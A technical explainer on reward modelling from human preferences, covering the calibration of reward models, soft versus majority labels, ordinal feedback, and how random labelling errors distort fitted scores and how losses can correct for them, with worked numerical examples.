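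In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one pick. The person behaves as the learner assumes unless the reward parameter is close to zero. In that case, the person is far more likely than the learner assumes to pick a number in a tiny interval that happens to contain the observed one. The interval can be so narrow that overall behaviour barely changes. The pick is still strong evidence that the parameter is near zero, but the learner's model does not account for this.

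Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the construction alters behaviour at exactly the points in the data. They also prove a positive result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model, given the true reward. The constant c, which is unrelated to consistency, is the minimum curvature of the log-probability of each action as the reward parameters change. It must be above zero for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter rises, it must not become more likely again if the parameter keeps rising. Under this condition, halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

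They tested this in simple grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged the effects of their actions. They also built a model of human play from 10 people's attempts at the landing game. The reward error shrank as the assumed model of the human became more accurate, and small modelling errors never produced large reward errors. However, the unknown reward in these tests was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so we can learn little from them about a neural network with billions of weights.

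For a single Bradley–Terry comparison, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the choice rate. This is 0.25 for an even choice but only 0.007 when the difference is 5, so the guarantee is much weaker for strong preferences. If raters pick the better answer 98% of the time instead of the 99.3% the formula implies, the fitted difference falls from 5 to 3.9. The same 1.3-point change in the choice rate moves the fitted difference for our weak preference by only 0.05.

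### What richer feedback recovers

Even a rater who never errs can reveal strength of preference by choosing between gambles. If the rater prefers a guaranteed vague answer to a coin flip between the correct answer and the wrong one, the vague answer's utility must be above the midpoint of the other two. Skalse and colleagues show that enough choices of this kind determine the utility of whole outcomes up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant.

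Absolute ratings could also supply the missing level, but Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that people who agree on which response is better may still score the responses inconsistently. Developers more often ask raters how much better one response is, then discard some of the answers. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

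Liu and colleagues treat each grade of preference as a probability, so a tie counts as 0.5. They trained reward models on labels generated by a larger reward model. A Llama-based model's accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 76.7% with two possible labels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. In a separate test with a fixed number of examples, making a quarter of them ties changed benchmark accuracy by less than 2 points but brought the predicted probabilities much closer to the larger model's, reducing cross-entropy from 1.04 to 0.33. Ties apparently improved predictions of how much better one response was more than predictions of which was better.

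The method assumes that grades match the true choice probabilities on average. This was true by design in the simulation, but it might not be true of human raters. The method also can't distinguish the spelling mistake from the dangerous advice, since nearly everyone would choose the same way in both cases.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use human labels to learn which range of score differences corresponds to each grade of preference. On 448 new comparisons with seven possible labels, their model predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Three older methods, with grade boundaries fitted afterwards, reached at most 16% and 49%. Gains in ordinary ranking accuracy were less consistent. With the same training data, the new method beat all three older ones on a standard benchmark when built on Llama, but not on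 Mistral or Zephyr.

They also report that the average size of a ranking mistake fell from 3.8 with a plain Bradley–Terry model to 0.5 with theirs. Some of this drop may reflect a change in the scale of the scores. They prove that if a model already places every training example in the right grade, multiplying its scores and boundaries by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so they add a penalty to keep the boundaries from growing.

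Chittepu and colleagues propose labels that record whether A's advantage over B is larger than C's advantage over D. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so the labels give direct information about trade-offs that ordinary comparisons leave open. They did not collect these labels from people. Using labels derived from the scores in their dataset raised the correlation with score differences from 0.29 to 0.36. Labels from GPT-4.1 on a smaller sample raised it only from 0.12 to 0.14, although the resulting model won 62% of its comparisons with the ordinary one, as judged by another reward model.

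Whitfill and Slocum's data on payments provide more direct human evidence. They built pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could judge each policy as a whole. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured the rater's preferred policy 90% of the time, and training on choices did so 83% of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. Raters took roughly 6–10% longer to state an amount than to choose. However, the payments were hypothetical, and a rater who doesn't notice that an answer is dangerous won't offer much to replace it.

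## When a reward model is calibrated, overall and locally

A reward model is calibrated when the probabilities it predicts match how often people choose each response. With ordinary comparisons, how often people choose a response is the only sign of how strongly they prefer it. A reward model can pick the more popular response in every pair and still get these frequencies badly wrong.

Let q be the predicted probability that a rater will prefer response a to response b, and let Y be 1 if the rater does and 0 if not. The model is calibrated if

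E[Y | q] = q for every value of q.

In other words, if we collect all the pairs for which the model predicts 70%, raters choose a in 70% of them.

### Expected calibration error

Few pairs have exactly the same prediction, so researchers group similar predictions into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

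ECE = sum over bins of (share of comparisons in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

Take 100 comparisons and, in each one, look at the response that the model scores higher.

| Average prediction | Comparisons | Raters agreed | Frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.045 |

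The ECE is 0.075. This model is overconfident, because raters agreed with it less often than it predicted in two bins and did not agree more often than it predicted in any bin. Raters agreed with it in 64 of the 100 comparisons, so its accuracy is 64%.

Measured calibration depends on the order of the responses in each pair. Datasets usually list the preferred response first, so the first response always wins, and a good prediction that it has a 70% chance of winning would look 30 points too low. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this by counting every pair twice, once in each order, with the label reversed the second time. In the table, we avoid it by always using the response that the model scores higher.

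### Calibration without accuracy, and the reverse

A reward model can be calibrated, be accurate, or rank responses correctly without doing either of the other two, though the three are easy to confuse. In this section, ranking responses correctly means giving the higher score to the response that most raters prefer.

| What holds | Model's prediction for its favourite | How often people choose it | Accuracy | Pairs ranked wrongly | ECE |
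|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 60% on every pair | 90% on half the pairs, 30% on the rest | 60% | 50% | 0 |
| High accuracy | 60% on every pair | 100% on nine pairs in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Correct ranking | 99% on every pair | 55% on every pair | 55% | 0% | 0.44 |

Developers can also improve calibration without changing the ranking. In temperature scaling, they divide every predicted log-odds by one number T, chosen to fit a held-out set of labels. A T above 1 pulls all predictions towards 50% but never past it. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Gemma-2-9B, a language model used to judge paired responses. The model's agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%, while its ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.083.

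The opposite can happen too. In one test in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a change in the training labels raised a small reward model's accuracy on a benchmark from 45% to 59%. But its cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer), rose from 0.73 to 1.13. Predicting 50% for every pair would have scored 0.69, so the more accurate model's probabilities were considerably worse than no information at all. (Cross-entropy reflects both calibration and how well a model separates good responses from bad ones, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.)

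### How local errors cancel

Suppose that for every pair of responses, a reward model predicts a 0.7 probability that people will choose the one it scores higher. Half the pairs are answers to medical questions, and people choose the higher-scored response 90% of the time. The other half are poems, and people choose it 50% of the time. Over the whole dataset they choose it 70% of the time, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but within each half it is 0.2. An overall average can't detect this local miscalibration.

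The error still affects training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score difference should be about 2.2 for the medical pairs and 0 for the poems, but the reward model gives 0.85 for both. If the reference policy writes each response half the time and β = 1, training raises the probability of the higher-scored response to 70% on both kinds of prompt. Correct scores would have raised it to 90% on the medical questions and left it at 50% on the poems. The policy therefore improves only half as much as it should on the medical questions, and it moves away from the reference policy on the poems for no benefit.

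Local errors can also include wrong rankings. If the two rates were 95% and 45%, the average would still be 70% and the ECE still zero, but where the rate was 45%, the model would always favour the less popular poem.

Weather forecasts can have the same fault, as Thies, Bengs and colleagues point out in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026). A forecast of a 30% chance of rain can be right on average even if it rains on 20% of such days in one weather pattern and 40% in another.

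Temperature scaling doesn't fix the medical example, because no single T turns the same prediction of 0.7 into 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other. Developers have to measure calibration separately for each kind of prompt or response, which requires them to guess where the errors might be. These measurements also take a lot of labels. With 20 comparisons in a bin and a true rate of 70%, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 0.08 between the predicted and observed rates by chance. Reducing that gap to 0.02 would take more than 300 comparisons per bin.

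### Overconfidence from hard labels

A hard label records only which response won. Suppose 7 in 10 raters would prefer response a to response b, but the dataset contains just one rater's choice, which was a. The training loss for that choice is −log σ(d), where d is the reward model's score for a minus its score for b.

| Score difference d | Predicted chance of a | Loss on the recorded choice | Expected loss on another rater |
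|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 3.00 |

The training loss keeps falling as d grows, while the predictions for other raters get worse. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the usual loss treats the winner's target probability as 1, which the Bradley–Terry formula gives only when the difference in score is infinite. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

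One label per pair need not cause overconfidence, though. If the network has to give many similar pairs the same score difference, and about 3 in 10 of those pairs have the opposite label, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 70%. Overconfidence arises when a network is flexible enough to learn each pair's label separately. Large language models are that flexible, which is one reason to train reward models for only a pass or two through the data.

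Majority labels cause overconfidence even without memorisation. Suppose ten raters judge each pair, and the developers keep only the majority's choice and drop ties. If the true rate of preference for a is 70%, the majority picks a in about 95% of the remaining pairs, so the best-fitting prediction is 95%. Using more raters per pair would push that prediction closer to 100%, and collecting more pairs wouldn't bring it back to 70%, because the developers have discarded the minority's votes.

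### Training on the distribution of judgements

One remedy is to keep the votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft preference label as an estimate of the true preference probability, such as the share of raters who chose a response. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss becomes

−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d),

which is lowest when d is about 0.85. The model no longer gains anything by pushing d towards infinity.

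Soft labels need several raters per pair, and a few may not be enough. If three people judge a pair with a true preference rate of 70%, they all agree 37% of the time, and the soft label is then 0 or 1, just like a hard label.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares Bradley–Terry models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority labels. Majority labels produced larger score differences. In one-billion-parameter models, they also gave worse cross-entropy on both test benchmarks for three of the four training datasets. On the fourth, HelpSteer2, majority labels did slightly better on one benchmark and the two were practically equal on the other. For an eight-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, a dataset of human votes, cross-entropy on the RewardBench benchmark was 0.58 with vote shares and 0.90 with majority labels. One of the four datasets, PersonalLLM,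 used votes from ten reward models rather than people, so its results are weak evidence about human disagreement.

*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* reports a similar result for graded ratings on several subjective tasks. Models trained on the full distribution of ratings were better calibrated than models trained on averages or single categories, and their predictive performance was comparable or better. They also needed much less correction by methods such as temperature scaling.

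Li and colleagues tested whether it is better to collect many votes on a few pairs or one vote on many. They trained one set of judges on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, and another on 50,000 pairs with one label each. The second set learned by reinforcement learning. A judge that stated a probability p received a reward of

1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 or 0 according to the label. If the true rate is 70%, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.75 and stating 1 earns 0.70. A judge therefore does best by stating the true rate, even though it never sees more than one label for a pair.

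The judges with one label per pair did better. For Gemma-2-9B, their ECE was 0.088 against 0.097, and their agreement with the majority was 87% against 83%. Li and colleagues credit the wider variety of prompts, but the training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Temperature scaling alone had reached a slightly lower ECE, 0.083, though with lower agreement.

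Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied all the labels in that experiment by playing randomly chosen personas, so these judges learned one AI system's imitation of a population. In a separate test on about 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people, the Gemma judge matched the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This is evidence of accuracy on human labels, but the test didn't measure whether the judge's stated probabilities matched how often people chose each option.

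### Calibration on benchmarks

*RewardUQ* measured ECE for reward models built on language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. ECE was below 0.1 on RewardBench for every uncertainty method tested. The smaller models mostly gave predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident in their stronger predictions.

Thies and colleagues studied the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2. They left out its "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct. Each remaining item has a prompt and four responses, one of them correct. They converted the four scores into probabilities of being the best response, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. They then pooled the predictions for all four positions, sorted them into ten bins and computed ECE.

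Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more gradual in safety and off-topic detection, whereas a small error can make a mathematical answer wrong and leave a model's confidence less informative.

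*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also found that accuracy and calibration improved together. An untrained baseline had 70% accuracy on RewardBench and an ECE of 0.27. One version of the paper's method had 81% accuracy and an ECE of 0.11, and another had 91% and 0.05. This ECE measures calibration on whether a response is bad, normal or good, so it isn't comparable with the pairwise figures.

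A reward model can be calibrated without being accurate. If it gave all four RewardBench 2 responses the same score, it would assign each a 25% probability of being correct. Exactly a quarter of the responses are correct, so its ECE would be zero, even though it could only guess which response was correct.

Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee calibration on which of several responses is best. Suppose people rank three answers and split evenly on every pair, but one answer comes first only a sixth of the time because people tend to place it in the middle. A reward model that scores all three equally predicts the even split on every pair correctly, but gives that answer a one-third chance of being best. The numbers come from an example by Thies and colleagues, with the roles of prediction and outcome swapped.

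A more basic problem is that these benchmarks mark one answer as correct and don't record how often people choose it. If raters split 70 to 30 and the benchmark counts the majority's answer as correct, a model that correctly predicts 70% will look underconfident by 30 points. Benchmark ECE therefore measures whether a model's confidence matches its chance of picking the marked answer and can't show whether the model predicts how often people choose each answer.

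### Calibration as rank

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use "calibrated" in a different sense. They compare each response with the reference policy's other responses to the same prompt. The calibrated reward is the share of those responses that it outscores, with ties counting half:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)), where z is drawn from the reference policy.

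A response that outscores 80 of 100 responses from the reference policy has a C of 0.8. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves C the same. If there are no ties, the reference policy's responses to each prompt have values of C spread evenly between 0 and 1.

To test an ordinary reward model, they took 10 random prompts from a dataset of helpful dialogue, scored 100 responses to each, and plotted the scores against the ranks. If the model were calibrated in their sense, every point would lie on the diagonal. On most prompts the points were far from it, by amounts that varied between prompts. They conclude from this that reward models are typically miscalibrated.

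The test involved no human choices, so it can't show whether the model predicted them well. A model that predicted every choice rate perfectly would still fail if its scores weren't evenly spread. Suppose a prompt has nine good answers of nearly equal quality and one dangerous answer. Accurate scores would put the nine close together and the dangerous one far below. Ranks would put a gap of 0.8 between the best and worst good answers, but only 0.1 between the worst good answer and the dangerous one.

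Ranks can still be useful for training because they put all prompts on a common scale and are unaffected by exaggerated score differences. Balashankar and colleagues estimated the ranks from 100 sampled responses per prompt, which keeps every estimate within about 0.14 of its true value with 95% probability. At the same divergence from the reference policy, training on these ranks gave higher win rates than the comparison methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summarisation. They measured these win rates with a larger reward model that agreed with human labels about 77% of the time.

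### Which uses depend on the scale of the scores

Multiplying every score by 3 has no effect on best-of-n. When ties are negligible, best-of-n changes the probability of a response from π(y | x) to

n × π(y | x) × C(x, y)^(n−1),

so the scores matter only through the ranks.

With a KL penalty, tripling the scores has the same effect as tripling β. This makes a uniform error in scale fairly harmless, since developers can compensate by choosing a smaller β. No single β corrects an error that varies between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have two possible answers whose true utilities differ by 1, but the reward model's scores differ by 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, then at β = 1 the better answer's probability should rise to 73% on both prompts, but on the second it rises to 98%. Cutting β to 0.25 corrects the second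 prompt but leaves the first at only 56%.

| Use of the score | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n, or training on ranks | Order of the responses to each prompt |
| Group relative policy optimisation, without a KL penalty | Relative spacing of the scores within each prompt |
| Training with a KL penalty | Size of the differences, compared with 1/β |
| Predicting how many raters will prefer a response | Size of the differences |
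| Accepting any response above a fixed score | Absolute level of the score |

Group relative policy optimisation, a common training algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. This division removes differences in scale between prompts, including any that reflect how much each prompt matters.

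In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares and one trained on majority labels gave similar results under best-of-n. Under proximal policy optimisation with a small KL penalty, the policy trained with the majority-label model soon got worse, as judged by a stronger reward model standing in for true utility. We would expect this if the majority labels had mainly exaggerated the score differences. But the policy trained with a third reward model, which also learned from vote shares and estimated a variance for each response, got worse quickly too, so training on vote shares evidently isn't enough to prevent the problem.

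### Calibrated to whose choices?

Calibration is always relative to a population of raters. A prediction of 70% may be correct for a group as a whole even if it is wrong for every individual in it. It can also be correct for one group and wrong for another, which matters when developers replace human raters with an AI judge.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) examines when a judge's errors distort the fitted reward. This depends on whether the errors correlate with features of the responses. If an AI judge chooses longer answers more often than people do on some pairs, and less often by the same amount on equally many similar pairs, the errors cancel and leave the reward for length about right. If it favours longer answers more than people do on every pair, the reward model learns to overvalue length. The judge's errors in how often it chooses the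 first answer could still average zero if we list each pair in an arbitrary order, because the longer answer would come first in about half the pairs.

Even a reward model with perfect local calibration to the intended raters can still score answers badly, because it reproduces the raters' mistakes. Suppose a warm, confident answer wrongly says that reheating makes the leftover rice safe, and 80% of raters prefer it to the correct answer. A calibrated reward model then scores the wrong answer about 1.4 points higher. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, training at β = 4 raises the probability of the wrong one to 99.6%.

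## Random labelling errors

Random labelling errors are labels that depart from the rater's considered judgement in no consistent direction. If a rater wrongly believes that reheating makes old rice safe and labels accordingly, the label is wrong but is not a random error, because it matches the rater's judgement.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from inattention or fatigue. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater in the PRISM dataset who scored a response that repeated the prompt word for word as 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, probably after careless reading. Unclear instructions also make scores inconsistent, because a rater who doesn't know whether tact or directness matters more may apply a different standard each time. One PRISM rater gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54.

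Some comparisons are harder than others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries on which 22 raters split 11 to 11, and another on which they all agreed.

In some cases the rater may have no considered judgement of a reply. One PRISM rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 cases in which a rater scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. It attributes 57% to the lack of any real preference, 32% to preferences formed on the spot and 9% to confusion about the task. It also reports that raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, so carelessness is only part of the explanation.

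Asking people to repeat their judgements gives a rough error rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose each person had a settled view and recorded the opposite with probability q, independently each time. The two labels match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)² + q². This equals 0.68 when q is 0.2. With so few comparisons, any q from about 0.12 to 0.31 is plausible. Some mismatches may also be changes of mind rather than errors.

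Raters also often fail to notice errors afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of responses and then explained each choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as their choice. They noticed the swap in only 9% of these trials, though they might have noticed more often if both responses had still been visible.

### What a constant error rate does

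Let p be the probability that a rater's considered judgement favours response a over response b, and let q be the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of that judgement. The dataset then favours a at the rate

(1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = q + (1 − 2q)p.

With q = 0.2, a true rate of 90% becomes 74%, and 60% becomes 56%. Subtracting ½ from each side shows the pattern more clearly:

observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2q)(p − ½).

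Errors pull every rate towards 50%, but as long as q is below ½, the majority's choice stays ahead. The score differences change more than the order does:

| True rate | True score difference | Observed rate | Fitted difference | Share of the difference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 29% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 79.9% | 1.38 | 20% |

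The observed rate can't exceed 1 − q, so no fitted difference can exceed log((1 − q)/q), which is 1.39 here. Small differences keep almost 60% of their size, while large ones lose most of theirs, so developers can't undo the shrinkage just by weakening the KL penalty.

Even a constant error rate can make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order if raters compare them with different opponents. Suppose A's true score is 5 above C's, and raters compare the two directly. B's true score is 4 above C's, but raters compare B only with D, whose true score is 2 below B's and 2 above C's. They also compare D with C. With an error rate of q = 0.2, the difference of 5 shrinks to 1.36 and each difference of 2 shrinks to 0.99. The fitted model therefore places B almost 2 points above C but A only 1.36 above C, so it wrongly ranks B above A.

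Collecting more labels doesn't remove the distortion, because it only measures the observed rate more precisely. It does help show which response is preferred, but errors increase the number of labels needed. If the true rate is 60%, an error rate of 0.2 cuts the lead over an even split from 10 points to 6, and detecting it with the same confidence takes nearly three times as many labels as it would without errors. At an error rate of 0.4, the lead is 2 points and detecting it takes about 26 times as many.

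### When the error rate depends on the pair

Suppose raters compare answers A and B each with answer C, but never with each other. A is a long technical explanation that takes effort to check, so raters often record the wrong choice. B is short and easy to judge.

| Answer | True rate of beating C | Error rate | Observed rate | True score above C | Fitted score above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
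| A | 90% | 0.40 | 58% | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| B | 70% | 0.05 | 68% | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Both answers still beat C in most of the labels, but the fitted model ranks B above A, even though A is better. More labels of the same kind would only make the wrong order look more certain. This happens whenever (1 − 2q)(p − ½) is smaller for the better answer, where p is the probability that the answer is truly preferred to C and q is the probability that a label is flipped. Here it is 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B.

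Each labelling error is random, but together the errors favour some answers over others. Answers that are hard to judge get too little credit when they are good and too much when they are bad. For example, if 40% of labels were flipped at random, an answer that should beat another only 10% of the time would appear to beat it 42% of the time.

If raters make more errors on some pairs only because the two responses are close in quality, answers compared with the same opponent keep their order. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters are less consistent on close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found some variation of this kind. Slight preferences were so inconsistent when comparisons were repeated that the paper used only strong ones to test its models. Answers can end up in the wrong order when pairs are hard to judge for some other reason, such as an error buried in a long calculation.

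### How much error the datasets contain

Rater agreement is the most common measure of label quality, and it varies widely. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, researchers and raters agreed 63% of the time. Participants in Wu's study agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56% of comparisons.

For other datasets, papers report a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, and finds that raters diverged on 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a much higher kappa of 0.890 for a newer dataset of 40,476 comparisons.

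Part of this spread comes from developers keeping different comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports agreement above 0.791, but it leaves out tasks where the raters' shared preference isn't clear enough. Agreement measured after this filtering doesn't show how often raters make errors on ordinary tasks.

Agreement rates don't distinguish labelling errors from differences of opinion. Two raters would agree 63% of the time if everyone held the same views but recorded the wrong choice with probability 0.245, or if nobody made errors but opinion split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair.

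*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels when they conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
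| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These are the percentages of suspicious labels, which aren't necessarily errors. The tool can't distinguish careless labels from honest minority views, or from correct labels on examples the classifier gets wrong.

The format of the data may explain much of the contrast. HelpSteer's raters scored each response separately, whereas HH-RLHF records which of two responses the rater preferred. The 321,600 examples are twice the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF's training data, which suggests that the team labelled each preferred response as good and each rejected one as bad. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one would then count as bad. A classifier that sees one answer at a time could easily flag that label as an error, even though the rater made no mistake. The figures of 39% and 48% are therefore poor evidence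 of how often raters make mistakes.

Human labels sometimes contradict the intended standard more often than random errors can explain. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels with the programmed reward on two simulated tasks in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases on one task and 55% on the other. Random errors would raise this figure to 50% at most, so the raters were probably judging by a different standard.

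### Experiments that add errors

Researchers can study the effect of errors by reversing some labels at random before training. The original labels already contain errors, so these experiments measure the effect of additional ones.

Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% reversed and fell to chance only at 50%. The average score difference shrank much sooner, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. This broadly fits the formula, in which errors compress the scores before they change their order. However, the larger model kept half of its average difference at the 33% error rate, while the formula allows a perfectly fitted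 model to keep at most 35%.

Reward models trained on heavily corrupted labels also relied more on answer length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed. The half-reversed labels carried no information about quality, yet the model still preferred longer answers.

In another test, Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, which nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. But Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group, so the errors were more like a consistent mistake about one kind of pair than random error.

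Errors in the test labels affect measured accuracy too. If they are unrelated to the model's own mistakes, the same formula applies, and a reward model that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 74% when q is 0.2. A fairly good model can therefore score low on noisy labels.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, trained a reward model on them and used it to choose the best of 20 responses. GPT-5 then compared the chosen response with the policy's default one. The table shows how often the chosen response won, both with ordinary training and with a corrected loss.

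| Policy and task | Training loss | 0% reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | Ordinary | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| | Corrected | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Ordinary | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| | Corrected | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | Ordinary | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| | Corrected | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
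| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | Ordinary | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| | Corrected | 81.5% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and a constant error rate mostly preserves that order if there are enough labels. The losses under ordinary training therefore probably come from having too few labels to average out the errors, and from networks memorising the mislabelled examples.

Training a model on many similar comparisons can average out random labelling errors. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, had language models judge which of two positions in a simple grid maze was closer to completing the task. One language model was right 76% of the time, but a score model trained on its labels was right 89% of the time. In a maze with a locked door, a weaker language model was right only 54% of the time, and the score model trained on its labels reached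 55%. Labels that are barely better than chance contain very little signal for the model to learn from.

The effect of labelling errors also depends on their type. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the error-free labels. The paper's predicted scaling trend still held, with a slightly looser fit. This is a mild test because these errors fall mostly on pairs with similar true rewards, as the fitted model assumes.

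Error rates in different experiments aren't always comparable. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels on a seven-point scale with random ones, and their ordinal model still learned something useful when half the labels were random. But a random label favours the wrong response three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of them.

### Correcting the loss

If developers know q, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

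p = (observed rate − q) / (1 − 2q).

An observed rate of 74% then gives back 90%. Wang and colleagues build this correction into training. Apart from a constant, their loss for each comparison is

−log[q + (1 − 2q)σ(d)],

where d is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label, including possible errors, so the scores themselves can fit the considered judgements.

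The correction also makes the model less responsive to surprising labels. Suppose the recorded winner's score is 5 points below the loser's. The gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.99 under the ordinary loss, but only 0.02 under the corrected loss with q = 0.2. This helps prevent the model from memorising errors, but a correct label from a rare expert also has little effect if the model already strongly favours the other response.

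In practice, q is unknown, so Wang and colleagues tune it. They prove that setting it too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that one response in every pair is always truly preferred. If raters' real preferences split 60 to 40 and they make no errors, a developer who assumes q = 0.4 will calculate a true preference rate of (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2, or 100%, instead of 60%.

Errors may also depend on which response appears first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that randomising the order turns two unequal error rates into a single rate. For example, rates of 30% and 10% become 20% if the better response was equally likely to be in either position. Randomising doesn't help with error rates that depend on the responses themselves.

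### Why labels alone don't reveal the error rate

An observed rate of 74% could come from a true rate of 74% with no errors, 80% with q = 0.1, 90% with q = 0.2, or 100% with q = 0.26. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of the observed rate, but it would not distinguish these cases. In the earlier example, the observed rates of 58% and 68% are also what we would see if raters never made errors and B really were better.

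Suppose the error rate q is the same for every pair. If 97% of the labels on one pair agree, q can't be above 3%. If developers also know that everyone's considered judgement on that pair is the same, q must be exactly 3%. But if the rate varies between pairs, knowing it for one pair doesn't determine it for any other. Developers then need outside information, such as repeated judgements, trusted labels or an assumption about which pairs have similar error rates.

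### Filtering suspicious labels

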